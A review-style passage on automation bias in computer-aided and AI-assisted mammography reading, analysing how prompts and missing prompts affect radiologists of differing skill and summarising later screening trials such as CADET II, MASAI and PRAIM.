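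Researchers can detect a change of threshold by comparing the first decisions of people who expect advice with those of people who do not. Gadala (2017) made this comparison in *Automation Bias*, a doctoral thesis from City University. The participants were clinicians deciding whether to treat patients at risk of glaucoma, and a calculator estimated each patient's risk. Gadala reports evidence that expecting advice affected clinicians' decisions before they saw the advice, and that some had shifted their threshold.

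This shows that experts can respond in this way, but not that mammogram readers do, because the clinicians had to weigh a list of facts about each patient rather than search an image. The result also exposes a weakness in studies that measure an aid's effect by comparing each person's decision before and after the advice. If expecting advice has already changed the first decision, the comparison will miss part of the effect. Gadala therefore recommends a control group that receives no advice.

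Readers missed many cancers that CAD had prompted correctly, and none of this explains why. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues suggest that when a correct prompt appears among several obviously false ones, readers may dismiss them all. A reader might then reject a cancer that she would have taken seriously without prompts.

### When a missing prompt is good evidence

A missing prompt is evidence against cancer, although readers were instructed to ignore it. In the set that Alberdi and colleagues assembled for their follow-up experiment, 9 of the 30 cancers and 18 of the 30 normal cases had no prompt. The probability of cancer was therefore 50% across the whole set but 33% (9 of 27) among cases without a prompt, even though the set included many cancers that CAD had missed.

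The same calculation works for any mix of cases. Dividing the share of cancers without a prompt by the share of normal cases without one gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which a missing prompt multiplies the odds of cancer. Here it is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5.

In the trial, four or five of the 60 cancers and 21 of the 120 normal cases had no prompt, so the absence of prompts had a likelihood ratio for cancer between 0.38 and 0.48. About 92% of cancers and 83% of normal cases had at least one prompt, so finding one anywhere on the mammogram multiplied the odds of cancer by only about 1.1. Readers who paid more attention to a blank printout than to a marked one were therefore using the more informative result.

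A reader who uses this information sensibly will still miss cancers that she would have recalled without CAD. Suppose 1,000 women have films that show an ambiguous area, and 40 of them have cancer. CAD leaves 30% of the cancers and 60% of the harmless cases without a prompt, as in the follow-up set, and the reader recalls any woman whose risk of cancer is above 3%.

| | Women | Cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
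| No CAD | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| With CAD, prompted | 412 | 28 | 6.8% |
| With CAD, not prompted | 588 | 12 | 2.0% |

Without CAD, she recalls everyone and finds all 40 cancers. With CAD, she recalls only the 412 women with a prompt, so she misses 12 cancers but spares 576 healthy women a recall. She would not have missed those 12 without the aid, so each miss fits the definition of automation bias, even though she has applied the same standard throughout. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on where the service sets that standard, not on how vigilant she is.

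The argument has a weak point. A reader who has already seen the films needs to know what a missing prompt means for the particular area she is unsure about, and in the trial, reader and computer tended to miss the same cancers. CAD correctly prompted 37 of the 45 easier cancers but, by one count, only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. If it left 80% of similar-looking harmless areas unmarked (an invented figure), the likelihood ratio for a missing prompt would be 0.18 / 0.80, or about 0.2, for the easier cancers and 0.73 / 0.80, or about 0.9, for the difficult ones. Even if CAD prompted eight of the difficult cancers, the most that the trial's totals allow, the ratio for those cancers would be about 0.6.

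A missing prompt is strong evidence against the cancers that readers seldom miss, but much weaker evidence against those they find hard to detect. Readers who learned from experience that a printout without prompts usually means the woman has no cancer would be right on average, but wrong to give it the same weight in an ambiguous case.

### The objection to "complacency"

Psychologists often blame errors like these on complacency. In the handbook chapter, Alberdi and colleagues object to the term, citing the psychologist Neville Moray's argument that calling operators complacent blames them when the fault often lies in the tool. The term does not fit their own evidence very well either. They note in their 2009 paper that CAD could mislead readers who said they did not trust it. A reader who drops a borderline recall because there is no prompt may also have examined the films with great care.

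Calling readers complacent has practical consequences, because a manager who believes it will tell them to try harder. That might help if they are searching less thoroughly because they trust the machine. It would do little for a reader who has raised her threshold without realising it, or one whose attention is already taken up by false prompts. The 2009 paper still includes complacency as one possible cause of a poorer search, but without eye tracking nobody can say how large a part it plays. Gadala uses "automation bias" for any error that an aid makes more likely, whatever the cause.

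### Remedies

Better instructions are the easiest remedy, and the PROMAM evaluation tested them. Before it began, Hartswood and colleagues explained to the radiologists how the algorithms worked, which cancers they might miss, and why prompts should not influence the final judgement. The radiologists used the explanations to make sense of some prompts but still treated prompts as evidence. The researchers concluded that asking radiologists not to do this was not enough, perhaps because the habit was involuntary. They proposed supervised practice to help radiologists recognise situations where it occurs.

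Hartswood and Procter suggest building the intended procedure into the reading process. Readers would record a decision before seeing any prompts, and afterwards could change it only from "no recall" to "recall". They could then never cancel a recorded recall because a prompt was missing. But they could still enter "no recall" and wait for the prompts. Alberdi and colleagues warn that extra steps may add to time pressure and so make the search worse.

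Alberdi and colleagues suggest including examples of incorrect prompts in training, just as flight simulators give pilots far more mechanical failures than they would meet in real life. They think that occasionally adding invented cases with incorrect CAD output to readers' normal work, to remind them how the tool fails, would probably work better but be more controversial. If the absence of a prompt really is evidence against cancer, though, too many of these cases would teach readers to give that absence too little weight and recall more healthy women.

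For the same reason, Alberdi and colleagues doubt that readers should ignore missing prompts altogether. They would prefer a simple rule that gives missing prompts roughly the right weight, but do not propose one. The rule would probably have to vary with the type of abnormality. PROMAM missed about 6% of calcifications and 27% of masses, so a missing prompt should usually reassure a reader more about a possible calcification than about a possible mass. It should hardly reassure her about an asymmetry.

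The software could also leave out prompts on features that the reader has already marked, or explain its prompts on request, although Alberdi and colleagues doubt that it could do this reliably enough to avoid causing new confusion. They also recommend fewer false prompts, which would leave readers more time and attention for the rest of the film but would also make a blank printout more convincing. If 27 of the 30 normal cases in the follow-up set had been free of prompts instead of 18, and CAD had missed the same nine cancers, the likelihood ratio would have fallen from 0.5 to 0.33. Readers would have had better reason to trust a missing prompt, and those nine cancers would have been even easier to dismiss.

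Gadala tested two ideas that do not depend on changing readers' habits. In simulations based on data from the British trial, pairing dissimilar readers improved the results of double reading. The second test varied how readily a spelling checker flagged words. The best setting depended on the users' ability and on the difficulty of the text.

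## Reader skill, case difficulty and the direction of the effect

If CAD, like Gadala's spelling checker, affects different users differently, an average over all readers can be as misleading as an average over all cancers. An earlier analysis of the British trial had sorted the cancers by difficulty, and CAD had seemed to help with the easier ones and hurt with the harder ones. In 2013, Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed the trial, sorting the readers by skill as well, and their results suggested that CAD had made the best readers worse.

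### Estimating one reader's chance on one cancer

A reader's skill, s, is their discriminating ability (Youden's index), calculated from their decisions without CAD. For example, a reader who recalls 80% of cancers and 15% of healthy women scores 0.65. Skill ranged from 0.37 to 0.76 and averaged 0.57. The difficulty of a cancer, d, is the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

The method assumes that each reader has some probability of recalling each cancer, since the same person may decide differently on another day. Nobody could measure that probability directly, because each reader judged each cancer only once in each condition. But many pairs of reader and cancer have similar values of s and d, and a regression can pool them. Povyakalo and colleagues fitted one logistic regression to the decisions without CAD and another to those with it:

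- p_un(d, s) is the estimated probability that a reader of ability s recalls a cancer of difficulty d without prompts.
- p_pr(d, s) is the same probability with prompts.

Logistic regression works with the logarithm of the odds, log[p/(1 − p)], which keeps every estimated probability between 0 and 1. Povyakalo and colleagues also converted d and s to log odds, with a small adjustment to avoid infinite values for cancers nobody missed. They then allowed nine terms in each formula: the first three powers of difficulty, the first three powers of ability, and three products of the two. Without the products, a given increase in ability would change the log odds by the same amount for every cancer.

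A formula with all nine terms would fit chance variation in the data too closely, so a stepwise procedure was used to choose among them. It starts with a constant, which gives every reader the same chance on every cancer. Each step adds the most informative term or removes one that has become redundant. The procedure stops when no change lowers the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is the formula's misfit, called the deviance, plus a penalty of 2 for each term. A new term therefore stays only if it reduces the deviance by more than 2, a lenient test that a useless term would pass by chance about one time in six. Besides the constants, the final formulas had four terms for reading without CAD and three for reading with it. Both included products of ability and difficulty.

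The estimated impact of CAD is the difference between the two probabilities:

imp(d, s) = p_pr(d, s) − p_un(d, s).

A positive value means that CAD helps that kind of reader with that kind of cancer.

Impact can also be expressed through decisions that changed. Povyakalo and colleagues call a decision "aided" if the reader recalls the cancer with CAD but not without it, and "hindered" if the reader recalls it only without CAD. A correct decision with CAD is either aided or correct in both conditions, and a correct decision without CAD is either hindered or correct in both. Subtracting one from the other removes the decisions that were correct in both, which leaves

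impact = P(aided) − P(hindered).

If CAD aids 10% of decisions and hinders 6%, its impact is 4 percentage points. Povyakalo and colleagues also fitted separate regressions to the aided and hindered decisions and subtracted one estimate from the other. This gave the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on which calculation is used, although both use the same data.

### Who gained and who lost

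Povyakalo and colleagues plotted the estimated impact of CAD for every combination of reader ability and case difficulty. The plot suggested that readers with an ability above 0.65 did worse with CAD, while many below that threshold did better. They used the threshold to separate the six most discriminating readers from the other 44, and split the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5. They then went back to the raw decisions.

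| Cancers recalled or prompted | 45 easier cancers | 15 difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 less discriminating readers, without CAD | 1,776 of 1,977 (89.8%) | 193 of 659 (29.3%) |
| 6 most discriminating readers, without CAD | 248 of 269 (92.2%) | 36 of 89 (40.4%) |
| CAD alone | 37 of 45 (82.2%) | 4 of 15 (26.7%) |

With CAD, the 44 readers' sensitivity on the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six best readers' sensitivity on the difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). These six also did worse on the interval cancers, by 12 points (1 to 22).

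The gain was about 32 extra recalls and the loss about 13. Over the whole trial, readers recalled 17 more cancers with CAD than without it, so the other two combinations of reader skill and cancer difficulty must have lost about two recalls between them. Without CAD, the best readers recalled 11 percentage points more of the difficult cancers than the other readers did. With CAD, the best readers recalled about 26% of them, slightly less than the others did without it.

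### The same tool with different readers and cancers

These figures can show how a change of readers or cancers might reverse the average effect. Let h be the share of readings by highly discriminating readers and q the share of cancers that are difficult. If CAD has no effect on the other two combinations, the change in overall sensitivity, in percentage points, is

1.6 × (1 − h) × (1 − q) − 14.5 × h × q.

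| Setting | h | q | Change in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial | 12% | 25% | +0.6 |
| Same readers, fewer difficult cancers | 12% | 10% | +1.1 |
| Same readers, more difficult cancers | 12% | 50% | −0.2 |
| More skilled readers, trial's cancers | 50% | 25% | −1.2 |
| More skilled readers, fewer difficult cancers | 50% | 10% | 0.0 |

The first row matches what happened in the trial. For the cancers in the trial, CAD would do net harm if the best readers did more than about a quarter of the reading.

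The calculation assumes that CAD would have the same effect on new readers and cancers as on those in the trial, that the best readers do not get more than their share of difficult cases, and that the rarity of cancer in a clinic makes no difference. It also leaves out false recalls. Even if these assumptions hold, the break-even point is very uncertain. Replacing the 14.5-point loss with either end of its confidence interval moves the point from a quarter to 16% or 59%. A hospital could not use the formula to decide which of its readers should have CAD, although Alberdi and colleagues suggested in 2008 that CAD might be inadvisable for some.

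### Doubts about the six best readers

Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the cut-offs after seeing where CAD seemed to do harm. Comparing the raw decisions above and below those cut-offs checks that the regression describes the data, but it doesn't test the result on new data. A confidence interval calculated after choosing cut-offs this way makes the result look more certain than it is. Lowering the ability cut-off for the top group from 0.65 to 0.60 would have added ten readers to it, according to the published distribution of ability.

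The evidence of harm also comes from only 89 decisions, made by six readers on 15 cancers, with one decision missing. The confidence interval is about as wide as one would get from 20 lost recalls and 7 gained ones if all the decisions were independent. But they were not independent, since one reader who handled the prompts badly, or one cancer that looked less alarming on the prompted printout, could have accounted for several lost recalls. An interval about 30% wider would include zero.

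Regression to the mean can also occur among readers. Povyakalo and colleagues selected their six best readers by scores without CAD, then compared those same scores with a second set. Some of the six were probably lucky the first time, so the group should have done worse in the second set even if CAD had no effect.

They reply that discriminating ability and sensitivity without CAD were not significantly correlated (p = 0.08), so they do not believe that regression to the mean had much influence. This is not convincing, because a p-value of 0.08 from 50 readers is poor evidence that two quantities are unrelated, and sensitivity is part of the formula for discriminating ability. The selection plainly favoured people who had done well on these particular cancers, since the top six recalled 40.4% of the difficult ones, compared with an average of 30.6% for all 50 readers.

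If that lead of nearly 10 points was all luck, the six would have fallen back to 30.6% even without CAD, which would explain about two thirds of the loss. Readers do differ in skill, so it can't have been all luck, but a rough calculation from the published distributions suggests that chance could account for up to half of the variation in ability scores. If half of the lead was luck, the estimated loss due to CAD shrinks to a little under 10 points, and its confidence interval includes zero.

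Regression to the mean is less of a problem for the gain among the other 44 readers. They make up most of the sample, so their average was close to the overall average. On the easier cancers it was only 0.3 points lower, so regression could explain at most 0.3 points of the 1.6-point gain.

A better reply appeared before the 2013 paper. In their 2008 analysis of the areas readers had marked, Alberdi and colleagues averaged both ability and difficulty over the two conditions. Suppose that, purely by chance, one reader scores 0.70 without CAD and 0.60 with it, and another does the opposite. Both average 0.65, so a group chosen by average score has no built-in tendency to decline. If anything, this method may hide harm, because a reader whom CAD hinders will have a lower average and may drop out of the top group.

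The pattern held in the 2008 analysis. For a reader with an ability of 0.50, the estimated benefit of a correct prompt was between 10 and 20 points on a cancerous area that 40% of readers had failed to grade as suspicious. For the most effective 10–20% of readers, prompts significantly increased failures on areas of about 50% difficulty. Alberdi and colleagues describe these as indications that "deserve further investigation". The result removes one serious objection, but it comes from the same 50 people reading the same films, so it can't show that another group of skilled readers would be harmed.

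### Harm from correct prompts

Blaming the loss on CAD's misses does not fit the regression estimates well, even though CAD missed most of the difficult cancers and skilled readers were the ones who might otherwise have recalled them. The largest estimated harm was 16 points among cancers that CAD missed, compared with 43 points among those it prompted correctly. The 43-point harm was for a reader with an ability of 0.758 and a cancer of difficulty 0.46, where the estimated chance of recall fell from 70.5% without CAD to 27.7% with a prompt in the right place.

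A missing prompt cannot have reassured anyone about these cancers. Alberdi and colleagues (2008) offer two other explanations. Prompts may distract the best readers, or the many false prompts may lead these readers to instinctively treat a slightly suspicious feature as less suspicious when it is prompted. Readers who do this would be using CAD as evidence, but in the opposite direction to what its designers expected.

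The figure of 43 points is probably much too high, though, because it is the estimate for the best reader in the trial, at the edge of the data, where the fitted curve is poorly constrained. The confidence intervals for the two probabilities are wide (50% to 85% without CAD, 14% to 46% with it). When Povyakalo and colleagues checked the raw decisions on correctly and incorrectly prompted cancers separately, they found no statistically significant effect on the best readers in either set, so the data do not show which kind of output caused the harm.

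The selected formulas raise a further doubt. For all cancers together, the largest estimated harm is 22.5 points, for the same reader at a difficulty of exactly 0.5. In the formula for reading with CAD, every term except the constant includes the log odds of difficulty, which are zero at that point. The formula therefore gives the best and worst readers the same 51% chance of recalling such a cancer. The formula for reading without CAD has no such restriction and gives the best reader 73.5%. Some of the apparent harm may come from the terms that the stepwise procedure happened to keep. (The loss of about 13 recalls in the raw data does not depend on either formula.)

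Other extremes in the same table complicate the view that CAD helps weak readers and hinders strong ones. Among cancers found by routine screening, the largest estimated harm was for the least discriminating reader, whose chance of recalling a patient with an easy cancer fell from 91% to 61%. The largest estimated gain was for the same reader on a much harder cancer. Only one reader in the trial scored below 0.45, so these estimates are probably another case of a curve being erratic at its edge. But there is no good reason to dismiss them and accept the ones for the best reader.

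### What the original trial found about ability

Taylor and colleagues found no evidence that CAD affected able and less able readers differently. Their results by profession do not suggest a difference either. Among radiologists, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 76–81% with CAD, almost the same as without it. Among radiographers, it was 71–81% without CAD and 69–79% with it, so they did slightly worse with CAD, if anything.

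The two analyses can both be right, because Taylor and colleagues compared sensitivity over all 60 cancers, whereas the 2013 paper found effects in particular combinations of readers and cancers. If the six best readers lost 13 recalls on difficult cancers and had no net change on the rest, their overall sensitivity fell by less than 4 percentage points, a drop that could easily go undetected with only six readers. Profession is also a poor proxy for skill in this trial, because without CAD, radiographers were not clearly worse than radiologists.

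Still, the trial's investigators got a negative answer to a simple question, and the positive answer came from a search through many possible patterns. The finding that CAD hinders the best readers therefore needed replication with new readers. Taplin's American study does not provide this, because the results reported in Patient Care are divided by case, not by the readers' skill.

### Later studies by experience

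Newer software, usually sold as artificial intelligence (AI), often gives readers a risk score as well as marking an area, so it can help them judge features as well as notice them. Most studies of it group readers by experience, which is not the same as skill. Grouping them this way avoids regression to the mean, because a reader's experience does not depend on her luck in the experiment.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), Goh, Du and colleagues had 17 radiologists in Singapore read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer.

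| | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | +4.7 (1.9 to 7.1) |
| 4 senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | +8.7 (4.5 to 13.0) |
| 4 consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | +2.0 (−1.9 to 6.4) |

Specificity did not fall in any group. The residents clearly improved. The consultants may not have, but their interval is wide enough to include the junior residents' gain. All the radiologists read the cases first without AI, then with it about a month after finishing the first reading, so practice could have produced some of the improvement, especially among trainees. The software was also stronger than the ImageChecker had been. On its own, it distinguished cancers from other cases better than the residents did and at least as well as the consultants.

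*Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* (Ramli Hamid, Ab Mumin and colleagues, 2025), a Malaysian study, found that AI improved results for both trainees and experienced radiologists, but each group had only two readers, too few to show much about the effect of experience. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found individual results by experience in 13 studies. Less experienced readers often gained more, but many of the subgroups consisted of one person. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of studies using layered X-ray images of the breast, found no significant improvement with AI for either junior or senior radiologists.

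None of these studies shows experienced readers getting worse on average. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice test for the harm more directly, and their results are evidence against the 2013 result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

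| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions misled readers at every level of experience, but the very experienced least. A small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar result. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable when reading without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

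These experiments do not refute Povyakalo and colleagues. An explicit rating from a computer influences a reader differently from a prompt that appears among several false ones, and falsely marking an aneurysm is the opposite error from missing a cancer. But if skilled readers resist bad advice better than others do, over-reliance is unlikely to be the reason CAD harms their performance most. Distraction, or a habit of discounting prompts, would explain it better.

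### Later studies by measured skill

The largest relevant experiment asked radiologists to estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the participants in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. At first sight, those who made larger errors without AI gained more from it. Each extra point of unaided error seemed to add 0.36 points of improvement, and the association was highly significant.

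The apparent link between lower skill and greater benefit was an artefact of a kind that may also affect the 2013 result. The calculation used the same unaided readings to measure both skill and improvement, so a radiologist who had an unlucky first session looked both unskilled and much improved. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another (split sampling), the association was no longer statistically significant. Years of experience did not predict the benefit either. The AI's accuracy mattered more. On a scale of 0 to 100, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI was off by less than 20 points and rose by about 17 when it was off by more than 80, though such large errors were rare.

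Split sampling would suit the British trial, whose 180 cases came in three sets. An analyst could rank the readers on two sets (120 cases), measure the effect of CAD on the third, and then rotate the sets. The six best readers would not always be the same, and any loss they still showed with CAD would be much harder to attribute to chance.

Skill may affect how much radiologists gain from AI after all, once their calibration (how closely their average confidence matches their actual accuracy) is taken into account. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used data from all 227 radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment and measured each one's ability on patients other than the one under consideration. AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists with lower ability gained more, but the association narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). When Martin held calibration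 constant, radiologists whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 points less from AI (p = 0.005).

That is more than the average gain of 0.52 points. The model therefore predicts a loss of nearly 0.2 points for an accurate radiologist with average calibration, which is too close to zero to count as evidence of harm. Both results are associations in one dataset, and neither was significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists.

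Studies outside medicine more consistently find that weaker performers gain most. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a written problem-solving task, in which AI raised the share of participants who found the root cause from 49.5% to 84.1% among the less educated and from 64.7% to 88.1% among the more educated. Regression to the mean cannot explain the larger gain among the less educated, because participants were grouped by education and not by their performance in the experiment, although the more educated group had less room to improve. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a field study of 5,172 customer support agents, in which the least skilled gained most from an AI assistant and the most experienced gained less, with occasional declines in quality.

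A smaller gain for skilled people is much easier to find than a loss. Skilled people make fewer errors for an aid to correct, so even an aid that never misled anyone would help them less. The 2013 paper's claim of harm requires the aid to cause them more errors than it corrects, and the later studies contain only hints of this.

Martin's other result suggests that calibration, which the British analyses left out, also matters. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with better calibration gained more (p = 0.026), perhaps because they knew when to defer to the AI. Measures of discriminating ability miss this, since two readers with the same score may differ in how well they know their own weaknesses. The British readers recorded how sure they were, both in their recall decisions and in their grades for suspicious areas, so their records would allow at least a crude test of whether the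 readers whom CAD hindered were the most skilled or the worst judges of their own skill.

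## Screening results in clinics, from prompts to deep learning

Most of the experiments described so far used selected cases, and no patient's care depended on the answers. By then many clinics were using CAD on real patients. In the US, where Medicare paid for it, readers used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

### Prompts in ordinary screening

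Three large studies of the older software seem to conflict. Joshua Fenton and his colleagues (2007) followed 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, and seven of them introduced CAD during that time. In Fiona Gilbert's CADET II trial (2008), two readers examined the films of 28,204 English women, and another reader examined the same films with CAD. Constance Lehman and her colleagues (2015) compared digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists read with and without CAD between 2003 and 2009.

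| Study | Comparison | Sensitivity | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton | No CAD, then CAD | 80.4%, then 84.0% | Specificity 90.2%, then 87.2% |
| CADET II | Two readers against one with CAD | 87.7% against 87.2% | Recall rate 3.4% against 3.9% |
| Lehman | No CAD against CAD | 87.3% against 85.3% | Specificity 91.4% against 91.6% |

None of the differences in sensitivity is statistically significant. Fenton concluded that CAD made reading less accurate. Gilbert concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to two readers, and Lehman concluded that CAD brought no benefit.

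Unlike the other studies, CADET II compared a single reader using CAD with two human readers. *Is computer aided detection (CAD) cost effective in screening mammography?* (Guerriero, Gillan and colleagues, 2011) used its data to compare the costs of these two arrangements. Because CADET II did not include a single reader without CAD, the comparison cannot show how much the prompts contributed.

The earlier British trial helps explain how CAD could match a second reader. Readers in that trial missed 15 of the 60 cancers about 69% of the time, missed 27 about 16% of the time, and never missed the remaining 18. Eckhardt and Lee's formula implies that two readers drawn at random would both miss at least 13% of these cancers. One reader who acted on every correct prompt would have missed 14.3%. A second human would have helped little more than the software, because human readers also tend to miss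 the same cancers as each other.

Readers in the earlier trial gained almost nothing from prompts, whereas readers using CAD in CADET II found about as many cancers as double reading did. Newer software, more practice or easier cancers might explain the difference, but this is conjecture. CADET II counted only the 227 cancers that at least one arrangement found, so its figures leave out any that both missed. Of the 227, 170 were found by both arrangements, 29 only by double reading, and 28 only by the single reader with CAD.

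Fenton and Lehman asked nearly the same question, and their results differ mainly in false alarms. Youden's index barely changed in Fenton's study (0.706 before CAD and 0.712 after), but it gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight. At about five cancers per 1,000 women, a three-point loss of specificity means 30 more false recalls per 1,000. The gain in sensitivity, which is uncertain, would mean about one more cancer detected per 5,000 women.

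*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports the same trade-off in an experiment with 19 radiologists, on a set that included 31 interval cancers. Readings with CAD identified 42.1% of the cancers, compared with 32.2% without it, but false recalls rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. All 19 radiologists recalled more women without cancer when they used CAD.

Perhaps radiologists recalled too many women when CAD was new and later learned to dismiss most prompts, which would remove both the extra recalls and any extra detections. That would explain why Fenton's and Lehman's results differ, but clinics also changed from film to digital images between the two studies, and the facilities and patients differed. Lehman's team also compared the readings of 107 radiologists with CAD to the same radiologists' readings without it. Their odds of recalling a woman with cancer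 were about half as high with CAD as without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). This resembles the harm in Taplin's experiment, but nobody assigned the cases at random, so the radiologists may have seen harder cancers where they had CAD.

### How the AI's role changes the formula

Deep-learning systems learn their criteria from large collections of labelled mammograms instead of using features that engineers specify. Most also score the whole examination, so a screening service can use them for more than marking suspicious areas. A meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, distinguishes systems that act as an independent reader from those that sort cases and those that display marks during reading.

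For cancers of class x, let m be the probability that the AI fails and h the probability that one reader misses the cancer. The AI fails when it makes an error in its role, such as leaving the cancer unmarked or giving it a low score.

| Role of the AI | Probability that the system misses the cancer |
|---|---|
| Marks areas while the reader decides | (1 − m) × hS + m × hF |
| Alerts a reader who has just decided against recall | h × [m + (1 − m) × r] |
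| Acts as second reader | h × m + (1 − h × m) × c |
| Chooses whether one or two people read the case | m × h1 + (1 − m) × h2 |
| Clears cases alone | m + (1 − m) × H |

The first row is the sequential model, in which the reader fails with probability hS when the AI succeeds and hF when the AI fails. In the other rows, r is the probability that the reader rejects a correct alert, and c is the probability that a consensus meeting dismisses a cancer that either reader had flagged. One reader misses the cancer with probability h1, and two readers miss it with probability h2. H is the miss probability of whoever reads the cases that the AI does not clear.

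All these quantities vary with x, so an analyst must average the whole expression over the demand profile. The formulas for alerts and second reading also assume that the AI's failures and the reader's first decision are independent within each class. That assumption is easier to defend when the reader has not yet seen the AI's output.

Shared difficulty has opposite effects in two of these roles. Suppose the AI misses 10% of cancers and a reader misses 20%. For simplicity, assume that nobody dismisses a cancer the AI flags when it acts as second reader, and that the AI doesn't affect how the reader works.

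| | Both miss 2% of cancers | Both miss 8% of cancers |
|---|---|---|
| AI is second reader | System misses 2% | System misses 8% |
| AI clears cases, reader sees the rest | System misses 28% | System misses 22% |

An AI second reader helps by catching cancers that the human misses, so it helps less when both miss the same ones. When the AI clears cases alone, the system misses every cancer that the AI clears, but overlap reduces the added harm because a human reader would have missed some of those cancers anyway. No reader can bring this system's miss rate below the AI's own 10%. A service that lets AI clear cases therefore needs a cautious threshold, even though it will then clear fewer healthy women.

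An AI can also be a better second reader than a human, even if it misses more cancers on its own. This happens when the average of h × m, the probability that the human and the AI both miss a cancer, is smaller than the average of h², the probability that two similar human readers both miss it.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested this role. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in that study, one radiologist with AI as the other reader found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. A much larger test began in England in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Software will replace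 the second reader at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026).

The design closest to the old parallel model adds the AI without removing any human readers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, in which two people read each case without seeing the AI's result, and a third settled any disagreement. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the case for it, two or three senior readers looked again with the suspicious regions marked. The AI's result could not have reassured the first readers about a particular case, although they may have known that the AI would be used to check their work.

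### The Swedish trial and cancers found between screenings

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is the strongest clinical evidence so far because it randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. It enrolled 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists (Lund University, 2026).

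*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final result on interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the detection rates below and a 44% reduction in reading workload.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
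| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The investigators had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the upper limit was below that, so the result met their criterion. But the interval is also compatible with no reduction. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is encouraging, though the investigators present that comparison as descriptive only.

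The rise in sensitivity, by contrast, is statistically significant (p = 0.031) and comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, the extra detections would still have raised sensitivity to about 78%.

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet 7.95 per 1,000 were found in the AI group and 6.76 in the control group. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest would be undetected cancers in the control group that had not yet caused symptoms, including some that might never have caused any. If the whole difference is counted as missed cancers, the sensitivity of standard reading falls from 74% to about 63%. The failure probability in the City University models covers every cancer present on the day of screening, and no trial can observe all of those.

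MASAI also combined two roles, so it does not show what each contributed. Removing the second reader from most cases cannot by itself find more cancers, so the marks or scores must have more than made up for the lost readings. Radiologists may also have been more willing to recall women in the top-scoring group because they knew cancer was more common there, as Evans and colleagues' work on prevalence would suggest. Nobody has separated this effect from that of the marks.

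### Alerts after the reader's decision

The German PRAIM study used a design much closer to what Hartswood and Procter had recommended in 1999. After the radiologist had judged an examination unsuspicious, its "safety net" displayed an alert if the AI had classified the examination as highly suspicious. The alert showed the suspicious location, and the radiologist could then change the decision, so an alert could add a recall but not cancel one.

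Eisemann and colleagues analysed 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of them. After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was slightly lower with AI.

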